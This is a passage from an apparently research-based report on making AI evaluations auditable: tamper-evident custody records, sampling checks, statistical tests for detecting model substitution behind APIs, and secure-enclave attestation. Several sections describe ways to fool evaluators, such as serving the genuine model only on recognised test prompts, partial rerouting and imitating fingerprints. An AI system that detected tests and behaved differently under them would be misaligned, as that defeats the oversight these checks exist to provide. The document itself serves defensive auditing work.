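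Industrial Bio-Test's replacement rats are most relevant to the record of runs. Every attempt should get a permanent number before it starts. If attempt 1,204 crashes, it stays on the list as a crash, and the repeat gets a new number. Debugging and tuning runs go on the same list with a label. A regulator can then compare the list with the developer's bill. If the list accounts for 300 million tokens and the bill is for 700 million, the evaluator needs to explain the other 400 million.

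Each attempt also has a transcript and, where another model marks the answers, a grader log. This log, which is easy to neglect, records the grader's version, its instructions, its verdict on each answer and any human override. Anyone with the transcripts and the scoring rule can mark the answers again years later without access to the model under test, so a regulator can retest the scoring, though not the model's behaviour.

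Corrections are added alongside the original entries and never replace them. When METR lowered its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, a proper record would have kept both figures and the transcripts that led reviewers to revise the estimate. At the end, the evaluator signs for the run, and the developer signs for the access, the snapshot and the serving configuration. The last entry states who will keep the files and for how long. The FDA counts the retention period from the regulator's decision, which seems sensible here too because a model may stay in use long after the test.

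### What current guidance asks for

NIST's main document on the subject, AI 800-2, gives voluntary practices for choosing and running automated tests of language models and agents, and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST has probably not finalised it. The International Network was still citing the draft in July, and a list of updates from NIST in early December does not mention a final version, though the list is too abbreviated to be conclusive.

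According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's July guidance builds on that draft and adds advice for outside evaluators, particularly on getting a model's best performance. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft for more on writing test code, and recommends version labels so that a reader can trace a result to the exact edition of the test.

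*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for what developers publish about chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. Most have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For example, the minimum for model versions includes stating which versions the developer tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, full credit requires an estimate of how far their capabilities differ from those of the released version. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could still score well.

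| Part of the record | International Network, 2026 | STREAM, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered protocol | Preregistration as best practice; no outside registry | Whether the developer preregistered what would disprove its conclusions |
| Receipt of access | No | No |
| Snapshot or weight hash | Model version; no hash | Versions tested and their relation to the released one; no hash |
| Serving configuration | Provider and known serving details | Safeguards in place |
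| Code commit | Yes | No |
| Prompts and settings | Yes | A sufficiently detailed description |
| Discarded runs | Settings tried and dropped; a purpose label on each log | Number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Transcripts | Full logs | One example question and answer |
| Grader logs | Yes | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed; no logs |
| Corrections | Problems found and what the evaluator did about them | No |
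| Signatures or seals | No | No, though a third party can vouch for withheld details |
| Retention | Yes, but no period | No |

An evaluator who followed the Network's guidance would have a good file for tracking down an honest mistake. The file would be much less useful to a regulator who suspected the evaluator, because the guidance doesn't call for a signature, a seal or a deposit with an outsider, so the evaluator could have rewritten any part of it. STREAM's example of good practice identifies a model version by date and time, which helps readers tell versions apart but gives them nothing to check against a weight file. It is reasonable for STREAM to leave out full transcripts, because it covers public reports and some of the transcripts could help someone make a weapon. STREAM suggests giving sensitive details to an independent body, which then states in the report that it has seen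 them.

Tests of agents are another gap. The Network's guidance largely leaves them to other documents, although it says many of its practices also apply to them. Agent tests need a fuller record than question-and-answer tests because tools, files and network access can all change the result. UK AISI expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents. A planned international standard is unlikely to supply the missing detail. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework for testing AI and omits technical details because the methods are changing too quickly.

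Developers' published reports have fallen well short even of the STREAM criteria. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against those criteria. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but the best-documented test in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20. None of the three reports gave full details of how the developer elicited the model's performance.

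All three reports predate STREAM. The researchers graded them against a standard they had helped write, though they invited the companies to object. They had also picked companies that were relatively open about such tests, so reporting at other companies was probably worse at the time.

An example from Reed and colleagues shows how much one field of the record, the question format, can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier single-answer format may have hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI had at least stated its format, so Reed and colleagues could later work out why the two comparisons disagreed.

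Software for producing these records also lacks tamper detection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current release produces unsigned reports that anyone handling them could edit. Hashes and signatures are planned, as is a mode that would hide the expected answers from the team building the agent but still let the test software check against them.

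### Hashes, trees and timestamps

The missing seals are the easiest part of the record to add, because the mathematics is old and the tools are free. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

An evaluator can therefore commit to a file without showing it to anyone. For example, one that wants to keep its 500 tasks private can publish the hash of the task file before the test. The regulator can check the file against the hash afterwards to confirm that the evaluator didn't swap any tasks. The hash hides the contents only if they are hard to guess. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file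 before hashing it and reveal the number along with the file.

A Merkle tree lets the evaluator publish a single hash for its 2,500 transcripts instead of a list of 2,500 hashes. The evaluator first hashes every transcript, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,250. Repeating this step leaves 625, then 313 (the odd one moves up alone), and after twelve rounds a single hash, called the root. Changing any transcript changes every hash above it, including the root.

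The tree also lets the evaluator prove that one transcript belongs to the set without handing over the others, which is useful if only a few are safe to share. The evaluator supplies that transcript and the neighbouring hash at each level, at most twelve hashes totalling 384 bytes. The regulator then recomputes the hashes up the tree and checks that the result matches the root.

For 2,500 files, a tree saves little space because the plain list of hashes would take up only 80 kilobytes. A signed list would do nearly as well and would be easier to explain in court. Trees are worthwhile for something as large as Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts, where the list would take up about 15 gigabytes but a proof for one transcript would still take less than a kilobyte. Larger systems already work this way. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for the actions of AI agents,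 cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates web browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

Logs like these can also show that a later version only added entries to an earlier one. If the evaluator sent the regulator a new root every evening and deleted Tuesday's failures on Thursday, the regulator could detect the deletion by checking Thursday's root against Tuesday's.

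A root has no date on it, so the evaluator sends it to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the time and signs the two together. The authority never sees the transcripts. Its signature proves that the root existed by that time, but the files may be much older. This proof is enough for a protocol, because the regulator wants to know that it existed before access began. For transcripts, the regulator also wants to know that the evaluator didn't produce them before it had access to the named snapshot. To check this, the regulator can issue a random number on the day access starts and require the evaluator to use it to set the order of the tasks.

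The last part of the record is a signed manifest, which lists every file with its hash and purpose. The evaluator signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. One signature covers the protocol, code, settings, run list and root, so nobody can pair the transcripts from one run with the settings from another undetected. Someone has to vouch that the public key belongs to the evaluator. An archive kept for many years also needs new signatures as older signing methods weaken.

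*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proves that a hash-and-sign record of this general kind exposes tampering, under standard assumptions about the hash function and the signature. But how much a regulator learns from the record depends on what it can compare the record with. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a grant-review system in which a checker compares the hash of the reviewed file with the original, a check that is informative because the funding agency holds its own copy.

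### Checking 60 transcripts out of 2,500

Suppose the model succeeded in 57% of its 2,500 attempts, and the evaluator changed 125 failures to successes before sealing the transcripts, raising the score to 62%. The root matches the altered transcripts, so the regulator can't find the fraud by checking hashes alone. It needs copies of the transcripts that the evaluator never controlled. The developer's server logs might work, or the regulator could run a relay that passes requests to the model and keeps a copy of the traffic.

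The evaluator must hand over the root before the regulator chooses which transcripts to check. The regulator then draws 60 attempts at random, asks for their transcripts with proof that each belongs under the root, and compares them with the independent copies. If the regulator announced its choice before receiving the root, an evaluator that had altered transcripts could restore the originals of those 60 and seal the rest with the alterations in place.

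If 5% of the transcripts have been altered and the regulator draws 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are untouched is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The regulator therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered transcript. (The true figure is very slightly higher because the regulator won't draw the same transcript twice.) One discrepancy doesn't prove fraud, but it justifies opening the remaining transcripts.

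The method is weaker against small changes. If the evaluator altered only 25 transcripts, enough to change the score by one percentage point, a sample of 60 would catch it about 45% of the time, and the regulator would need to check about 280 to get back to 95%. The regulator can improve these odds by considering the evaluator's motive. An evaluator who wants a higher score has no reason to alter the successes, so every altered transcript will be among the 1,550 reported as solved. If 125 were altered, a sample of 60 from that group would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. For a test of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator may want a lower score, the regulator should sample the reported failures.

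Sampling is necessary only if the comparison takes human effort. A computer could compare all 2,500 hashes instantly if the evaluator and the developer stored their text in an identical format, but the evaluator's transcript also contains tool outputs and scaffold messages arranged differently from the server log, so somebody has to reconcile the two. The developer may also have agreed not to keep logs of the evaluator's traffic, or the contract may restrict sharing them. The best argument for the relay is that comparing the two copies proves nothing if the developer and the evaluator are colluding.

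### What a seal cannot show

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that its contents were true. Industrial Bio-Test could have hashed and timestamped its invented blood results, and the file would have passed every check. Similarly, if a worker smuggles a clean sample into a drug test at the right temperature, the custody form will show no problem. Evaluators should seal each transcript as the attempt ends rather than when they write the report, because that leaves less opportunity to invent results.

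An evaluator could also prepare two complete records, one showing 57% and one showing 62%, seal both on the same day and reveal whichever it prefers. Both would have valid signatures and timestamps. Certificate Transparency addresses the general problem by using public logs and checking that different people see consistent versions of them. Newer AI tools don't always include these safeguards. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), for example, presents a system for recording decisions made under AI policies and acknowledges that the system has no public service or outside witnesses. For evaluations, a simpler fix is for the regulator to accept one root for each registered protocol by a deadline and ignore any that arrive later.

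A urine specimen is in one place at a time, so a list of everyone who held it is very informative. Such a list is less informative for model weights, because anyone with access to a weight file can copy it without altering the original or its hash. The custody record can show that the evaluator tested a file identical to the one the developer registered, but not that no other copies exist or that nobody trained a copy further and put it into service. Who has held the weights is a question for the company's security staff. Rounding the weights or saving them in a different format changes the hash, so the record has to list each conversion along with the hashes before and after.

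A dispute may also arise after the developer has withdrawn the model. If nobody kept the snapshot, the evaluation can't be repeated on the same model. Storing it is fairly easy, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It is harder to keep the file secret and to keep the old inference software working on newer chips. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would help with a dispute over a released model, but the promise might not cover an early checkpoint that only outside testers saw. A regulator could require the developer to keep every snapshot behind a reported result, with its serving configuration, until the period for challenges has passed.

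Both sides should agree in advance how close a retest must come to the original result. Two runs of 2,500 attempts on the same snapshot could differ by nearly three percentage points by chance alone, so a retest at 60% would not contradict the original 62%. A retest at 54% would suggest that the snapshot, the setup or the original record was not as described.

Most outside evaluators never hold the weights, but they can ask the developer for a hash of the weights and put it in the record. The hash ties the developer to one file, so an inspector who later visits the company can demand a file that matches. But the developer could give the hash of one snapshot and serve another, and every hash in the record would still be correct. Detecting this requires evidence from the hardware that ran the model, or a way to recognise a model from its answers.

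## Testing whether an interface serves the claimed model

The simplest way to recognise a model from its answers is to ask it what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this on several open models, questioning each one 500 times. The models could give their family name and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An operator can also fake the name. When the researchers added a system prompt telling models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

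An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers needs something to compare the answers with, ideally a trusted copy of the model. The evaluator can't just check that the two texts are identical, because even a server running the claimed model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

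A model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

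The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the order depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one ranks first and so change the rest of the answer.

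The company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the server. On a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. The fix would also be of limited use to an outside evaluator, whose own copy of the model may run on different chips and software. Cai and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare temperature-zero answers from commercial services with answers from their own copies of two open models, and never got an exact match.

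A single mismatched answer is not evidence that the model was substituted. The evaluator has to determine whether the interface's answers differ from the claimed model's by more than chance and ordinary engineering would explain.

### Fifty answers to one question

Suppose the claimed model begins its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 90% of the time and otherwise with "No", while a cheaper substitute begins with "Yes" only 70% of the time. Before sending the prompt 50 times, the evaluator decides to reject the operator's claim if 40 or fewer answers begin with "Yes".

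A server running the claimed model would average 45 and fall to 40 or below about 2.5% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The substitute would average 35 and fall to 40 or below about 96% of the time, which is the test's power, the share of real substitutions it detects.

These are good odds for 50 very short answers, but they assume that the operator reroutes every request. If the operator sends only some requests to the substitute, the test's statistical power falls quickly.

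| Share of requests rerouted | Answers beginning "Yes" | Power with 50 answers | Answers needed for 96% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 96% | 50 |
| 50% | 80% | 56% | about 170 |
| 20% | 86% | 15% | about 900 |
| 10% | 88% | 7% | about 3,300 |

Halving the share of rerouted requests roughly quadruples the number of answers the evaluator needs to detect the rerouting. But rerouting just 10% of attempts to a model that succeeds half as often would lower a true score of 62% to about 59%.

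The evaluator would do much better with a prompt that sometimes makes the substitute write something the claimed model practically never would. If half of the substitute's answers were like this and 10% of requests were rerouted, about one answer in twenty would reveal the substitution, and 59 prompts would produce at least one such answer 95% of the time. For this reason, several of the newer tests look for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average.

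### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended the comparison from one token to whole answers. The test needs a set of prompts and two sets of answers, one from the interface and one from a trusted copy with the same settings. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers. To compute it, the evaluator takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The evaluator then averages this count over pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the interface, and pairs with one answer from each. The statistic is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third.

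In the "Yes" or "No" example, two answers from the claimed model match 82% of the time, two from the substitute match 58% of the time, and one from each match 66% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If both sets of answers came from the same model, it would be zero apart from chance. With only 10% of requests rerouted, it would be 0.0008, a hundredth of the value under full substitution, so this kind of test is weak at detecting partial rerouting.

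The evaluator can check whether a value such as 0.08 could be luck by shuffling the answers between the two piles many times and recomputing the statistic each time. If the original value is larger than nearly all the values from the shuffled piles, the original piles probably came from different sources.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The simulated changes included rounded weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test detected swaps to a different model more easily. Among 13 models, it caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

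Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model, and together they covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These failures don't show that anyone swapped a model, since rounding or a wrongly implemented setting could also cause them. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that the company knew nothing of the study before its release.

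Cai and colleagues tried the same test against an operator who wants to avoid detection. They mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a rounded copy of it. When the rounded copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the rounded copy. Gao and colleagues' higher median power also includes results for cruder changes, such as watermarks and 4-bit rounding.

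A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), copes much better with partial rerouting. It also deals with a problem that affects all such tests, which is that honest companies use different settings and rarely document them. The evaluator runs each returned answer through its own copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable the answer is. For every token, it takes the surprisal *s* (minus the logarithm of the token's probability) and subtracts the surprisal *H* that the model would produce on average at that point. It then adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

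z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero, and a score above 3 is very unusual. Before counting the high scores, the evaluator picks the temperature that centres the batch around zero. This removes most of the effect of settings, which shift all the answers together, but a substitute's odd answers still stand out. The evaluator flags the interface if there are more high scores than honest configurations of the model would produce.

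When 10% of 200 prompts were rerouted, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. On short answers, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a rival test based on token ranks never detected 10% rerouting when they had to allow for the same range of honest settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one processor.

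The method performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, served by its developer. With ordinary user settings, it never detected this substitute at 10% rerouting and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. When another company served that older release, the method detected it 69% of the time at 10% rerouting. The worst result is worrying for regulators because a developer who wanted to mislead an evaluator would probably use a similar substitute, such as an earlier checkpoint of the same model on its own servers.

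### Token probabilities

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. These probabilities are far more informative than the text, because the evaluator can read a figure like 90% directly instead of estimating it from 50 answers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) check whether an interface has changed over time. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. Rounding makes these values vary between identical requests, so they repeat the request and average each candidate's value. They then take the mean absolute difference between the averages from two dates, and test whether it could be due to chance by shuffling the responses between the dates.

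They tried the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. A randomly chosen comparison of the original with an altered copy scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself about 92% of the time, against 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 50% for guessing. The method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one interface every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

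During a run, evaluators could send a few dozen one-token requests, which could reveal a change in the model snapshot or serving software that is too small to show up in repeated tasks.

However, many interfaces don't return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025, OpenAI returned the 20 highest probabilities and Anthropic returned none. Operators have reasons to withhold them. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that the full set of a model's output scores identifies the model and can reveal whether an update changed its final layer or something else, such as a hidden prompt. After researchers showed how to reconstruct the full set from an interface, several large companies removed or restricted the feature that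 made this possible.

### Fingerprint prompts

Other methods use questions chosen because different models answer them differently. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved an operator money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons is a small sample, though, and a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

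In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) test an interface by asking it for random digits or coin flips. Models' answers to such requests aren't truly random, and their patterns differ from model to model. A classifier trained on labelled samples is used to recognize these patterns in the interface's answers. Before contacting the suspect interface, the evaluator runs a small pilot to determine how many questions the audit needs. For pairs of models whose patterns differed enough, when an operator rerouted 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that were serving the same model, because their rounding and software differed. After a flag, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model itself differs or only the way it is served.

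The best evidence that commercial services substitute models comes from fingerprinting. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

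The study treats a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and notes that one match does not show which model will answer later requests. Operators can also try to defeat the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by buying access directly from the developer, but it must then consider whether the developer is serving the claimed model.

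### Checks that need the operator's help

Stronger checks are possible if the operator keeps extra data and the checker has the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating text. Once every 32 tokens, the server encodes the 128 largest activations in the final layer as a 258-byte code. The checker later runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the answer, and compares the largest activations with the code. Large values work best because rounding errors affect them least.

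The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong order of magnitude, or if their digits differ too much. In the tests, honest servers with different chips and software produced at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect it to have trouble with light extra training, small changes to the prompt and some kinds of rounding. Its codes for 300 million generated tokens would fit in 2.4 gigabytes.

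It also leaves a loophole, because the codes show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the claimed model over it once to produce valid codes.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by also checking the random choice of tokens. In common serving software, the server adds random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. A number called a seed determines the noise, so a checker who knows the seed can add the same noise and predict the token. The server and the checker agree on more than 98% of tokens. Where they disagree, the checker measures how far the server's token scored below the checker's top choice, then averages these gaps over many tokens. The test separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300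 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

At temperature zero there is no noise, so a checker with the weights can use the method without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could then serve the real model only at temperature zero.

Both methods suit models with public weights. Outsiders can't run them on a closed model, but an inspector working on the developer's premises could. After checking the weight file against its registered hash, the inspector could replay the regulator's random sample of 60 transcripts, using the recorded seeds. This would tie the answers to that file, which checking the hash alone can't do. The replay would work only if the developer had kept the seeds and the exact text the model received, and had used sampling software that the inspector could reproduce.

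### What the evaluator can compare with

Without an inspector, the value of a test depends on what the evaluator can use as a reference.

| Model under test | Available reference | What a match would support |
|---|---|---|
| Open model run by a hosting company | The evaluator's own copy of the weights | The host serves those weights |
| Closed model from a reseller | The developer's interface | The reseller serves what the developer serves |
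| Released closed model from its developer | Earlier answers from the same interface | Nothing detectable has changed |
| Unreleased closed model from its developer | None outside the company | Only that the same system answered throughout |

The last row applies to a regulator who wants to know about a model before its release. The developer can supply reference answers, but the developer's claim is the one in doubt. Testing whether two sources are the same requires a second source that the developer doesn't control, so better statistics won't solve this problem.

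*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence of model substitution in the reasoning summaries that some closed services return, because models with similar designs or training can give answers that largely overlap. The summaries may provide a better signal, but the evaluator would still need to know what the genuine model's summaries look like.

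### The Volkswagen precedent

An operator can also serve the claimed model during every test and cheat the rest of the time. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars for years. American regulators tested cars indoors on rollers, following a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's software, a "defeat device" under US law, monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether a test was under way. It turned the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road.

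In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. Engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them in ordinary traffic, including a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed emissions tests on rollers in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

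Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. It had installed the deceptive software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

An AI company's servers could detect a test more easily than Volkswagen's software did. They can recognise an evaluator by its account or its special permissions, and often by its prompts. Cai and colleagues describe how an operator could keep a list of known test questions, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Many identity tests are also conspicuous, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask the same question ten times. The prompts in *API-TAIL* are harder to spot because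 they include real users' conversations and the evaluator sends each one only once.

An evaluator can run the equivalent of a road test by sending the same prompts from its official account and from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to it. It then compares the answers, using those from the official account as the reference, so it doesn't need the weights. The accounts must have the same safeguards and settings, or the test will detect those differences instead. This evidence is weaker than in the West Virginia case, where engineers could compare a physical measurement with a legal limit. A difference in answers would show that the developer treats the accounts differently, but not which account gets the model named in the report. The test also can't be run before release, when there are no customer accounts.

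### Linking the tested snapshot to the released one

After release, the evaluator can check whether customers are getting the model it tested, but only if it collected a baseline during the evaluation. The baseline could be ten answers to each of 25 ordinary-looking prompts, plus token probabilities if the interface provides them. Collecting it on several days shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The evaluator keeps the prompts private and adds a hash of the answers to the custody record.

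Once the model is on sale, the evaluator sends the same prompts from customer accounts at irregular times and compares the answers with the baseline. Gao and colleagues designed their test with this use in mind, and propose comparing an interface's current answers with its earlier ones to check whether it has changed.

A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, so the evaluator should confirm any alarm with a fresh set of answers before raising it with the developer. If the two sets of answers are independent, the chance that both produce false alarms is 1 in 10,000.

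Real changes are also common. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At one hosting company, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about two per endpoint per year. Their method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or a new system prompt, any of which might matter. In 2025, xAI's Grok model on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other.

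A detectable change may have little effect on the score the regulator cares about. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of answers explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. When a change is confirmed, it is therefore sensible to ask the developer what it changed, and to rerun at least part of the original test if the explanation is vague or involves the weights.

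A match is useful even though nobody has established which weights are behind the name. If customers' answers are indistinguishable from those the evaluator collected, the 62% probably applies to the product on sale. Whether a difference is detected depends on the test's sensitivity, and a change that affects only rare requests might not show up in 25 ordinary prompts. An experiment by Gao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They gave a small Llama model extra training on computer code, and after a single pass through 1,000 examples, their test could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

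## Proving a run with secure hardware or cryptography

When a developer supplies both the model and the reference answers, tests on the text alone cannot establish which weights produced a result. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can tie the result to a specific weight file, even if nobody outside the company sees that file. Both methods have improved quickly since 2024, but the published demonstrations cover short question-and-answer tests and single replies, not long agent tests.

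### Hardware that signs what it loaded

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the firmware and software it loads. It signs these hashes, called "measurements", with a secret key that should never leave the chip. A remote user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the measurements with those of software that someone has inspected. Engineers call this remote attestation.

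In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation that runs in a secure enclave, so that the evaluator never sees the developer's weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The evaluator and the regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The enclave then starts, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in its signed attestation. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its code and questions so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test and releases a single overall result.

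The enclave also signs a certificate and sends it to a public log. In the running example, the certificate would contain hashes of the weights, the test code and the task file, along with the 62% figure. A regulator could then rely on the figure without trusting the developer's statement about the snapshot or the evaluator's arithmetic, but it would have to trust the company that made the secure hardware, which for this prototype was Amazon.

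Schnabl and colleagues used their small prototype to run Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They had to round the model's weights to four bits to save memory. The rounded model scored 51.4% on MMLU, the knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for an unrounded copy on an ordinary GPU.

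Amazon's enclaves ran on general-purpose processors, which made the test slow. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, the 2,500 attempts in the running example would take about 16 days instead of three and a half hours, but would still cost only about $145. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's H100 chip already supported enclaves in 2025, but the model had to fit on one chip.

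For larger models, the protocol first has an enclave make the rounded copy and certify that it came from the full model. The score still applies only to the copy. A gap of 7.5 points on MMLU, partly due to a shorter context, is a good reason not to attribute that score to the original.

Releasing only the overall result keeps the questions secret, but then nobody can check the transcripts for broken tasks or cheating. The enclave could encrypt the transcripts for the regulator and put their hash in the certificate. The developer might object, because someone could then write test code to smuggle the model's weights out in the transcripts.

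### Attacks by whoever owns the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that undermine these certificates. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers built WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven and Birmingham built Battering RAM. Their interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven says its own device cost less than 50 euros.

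Battering RAM's interposer board behaves normally during the machine's start-up checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack works on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

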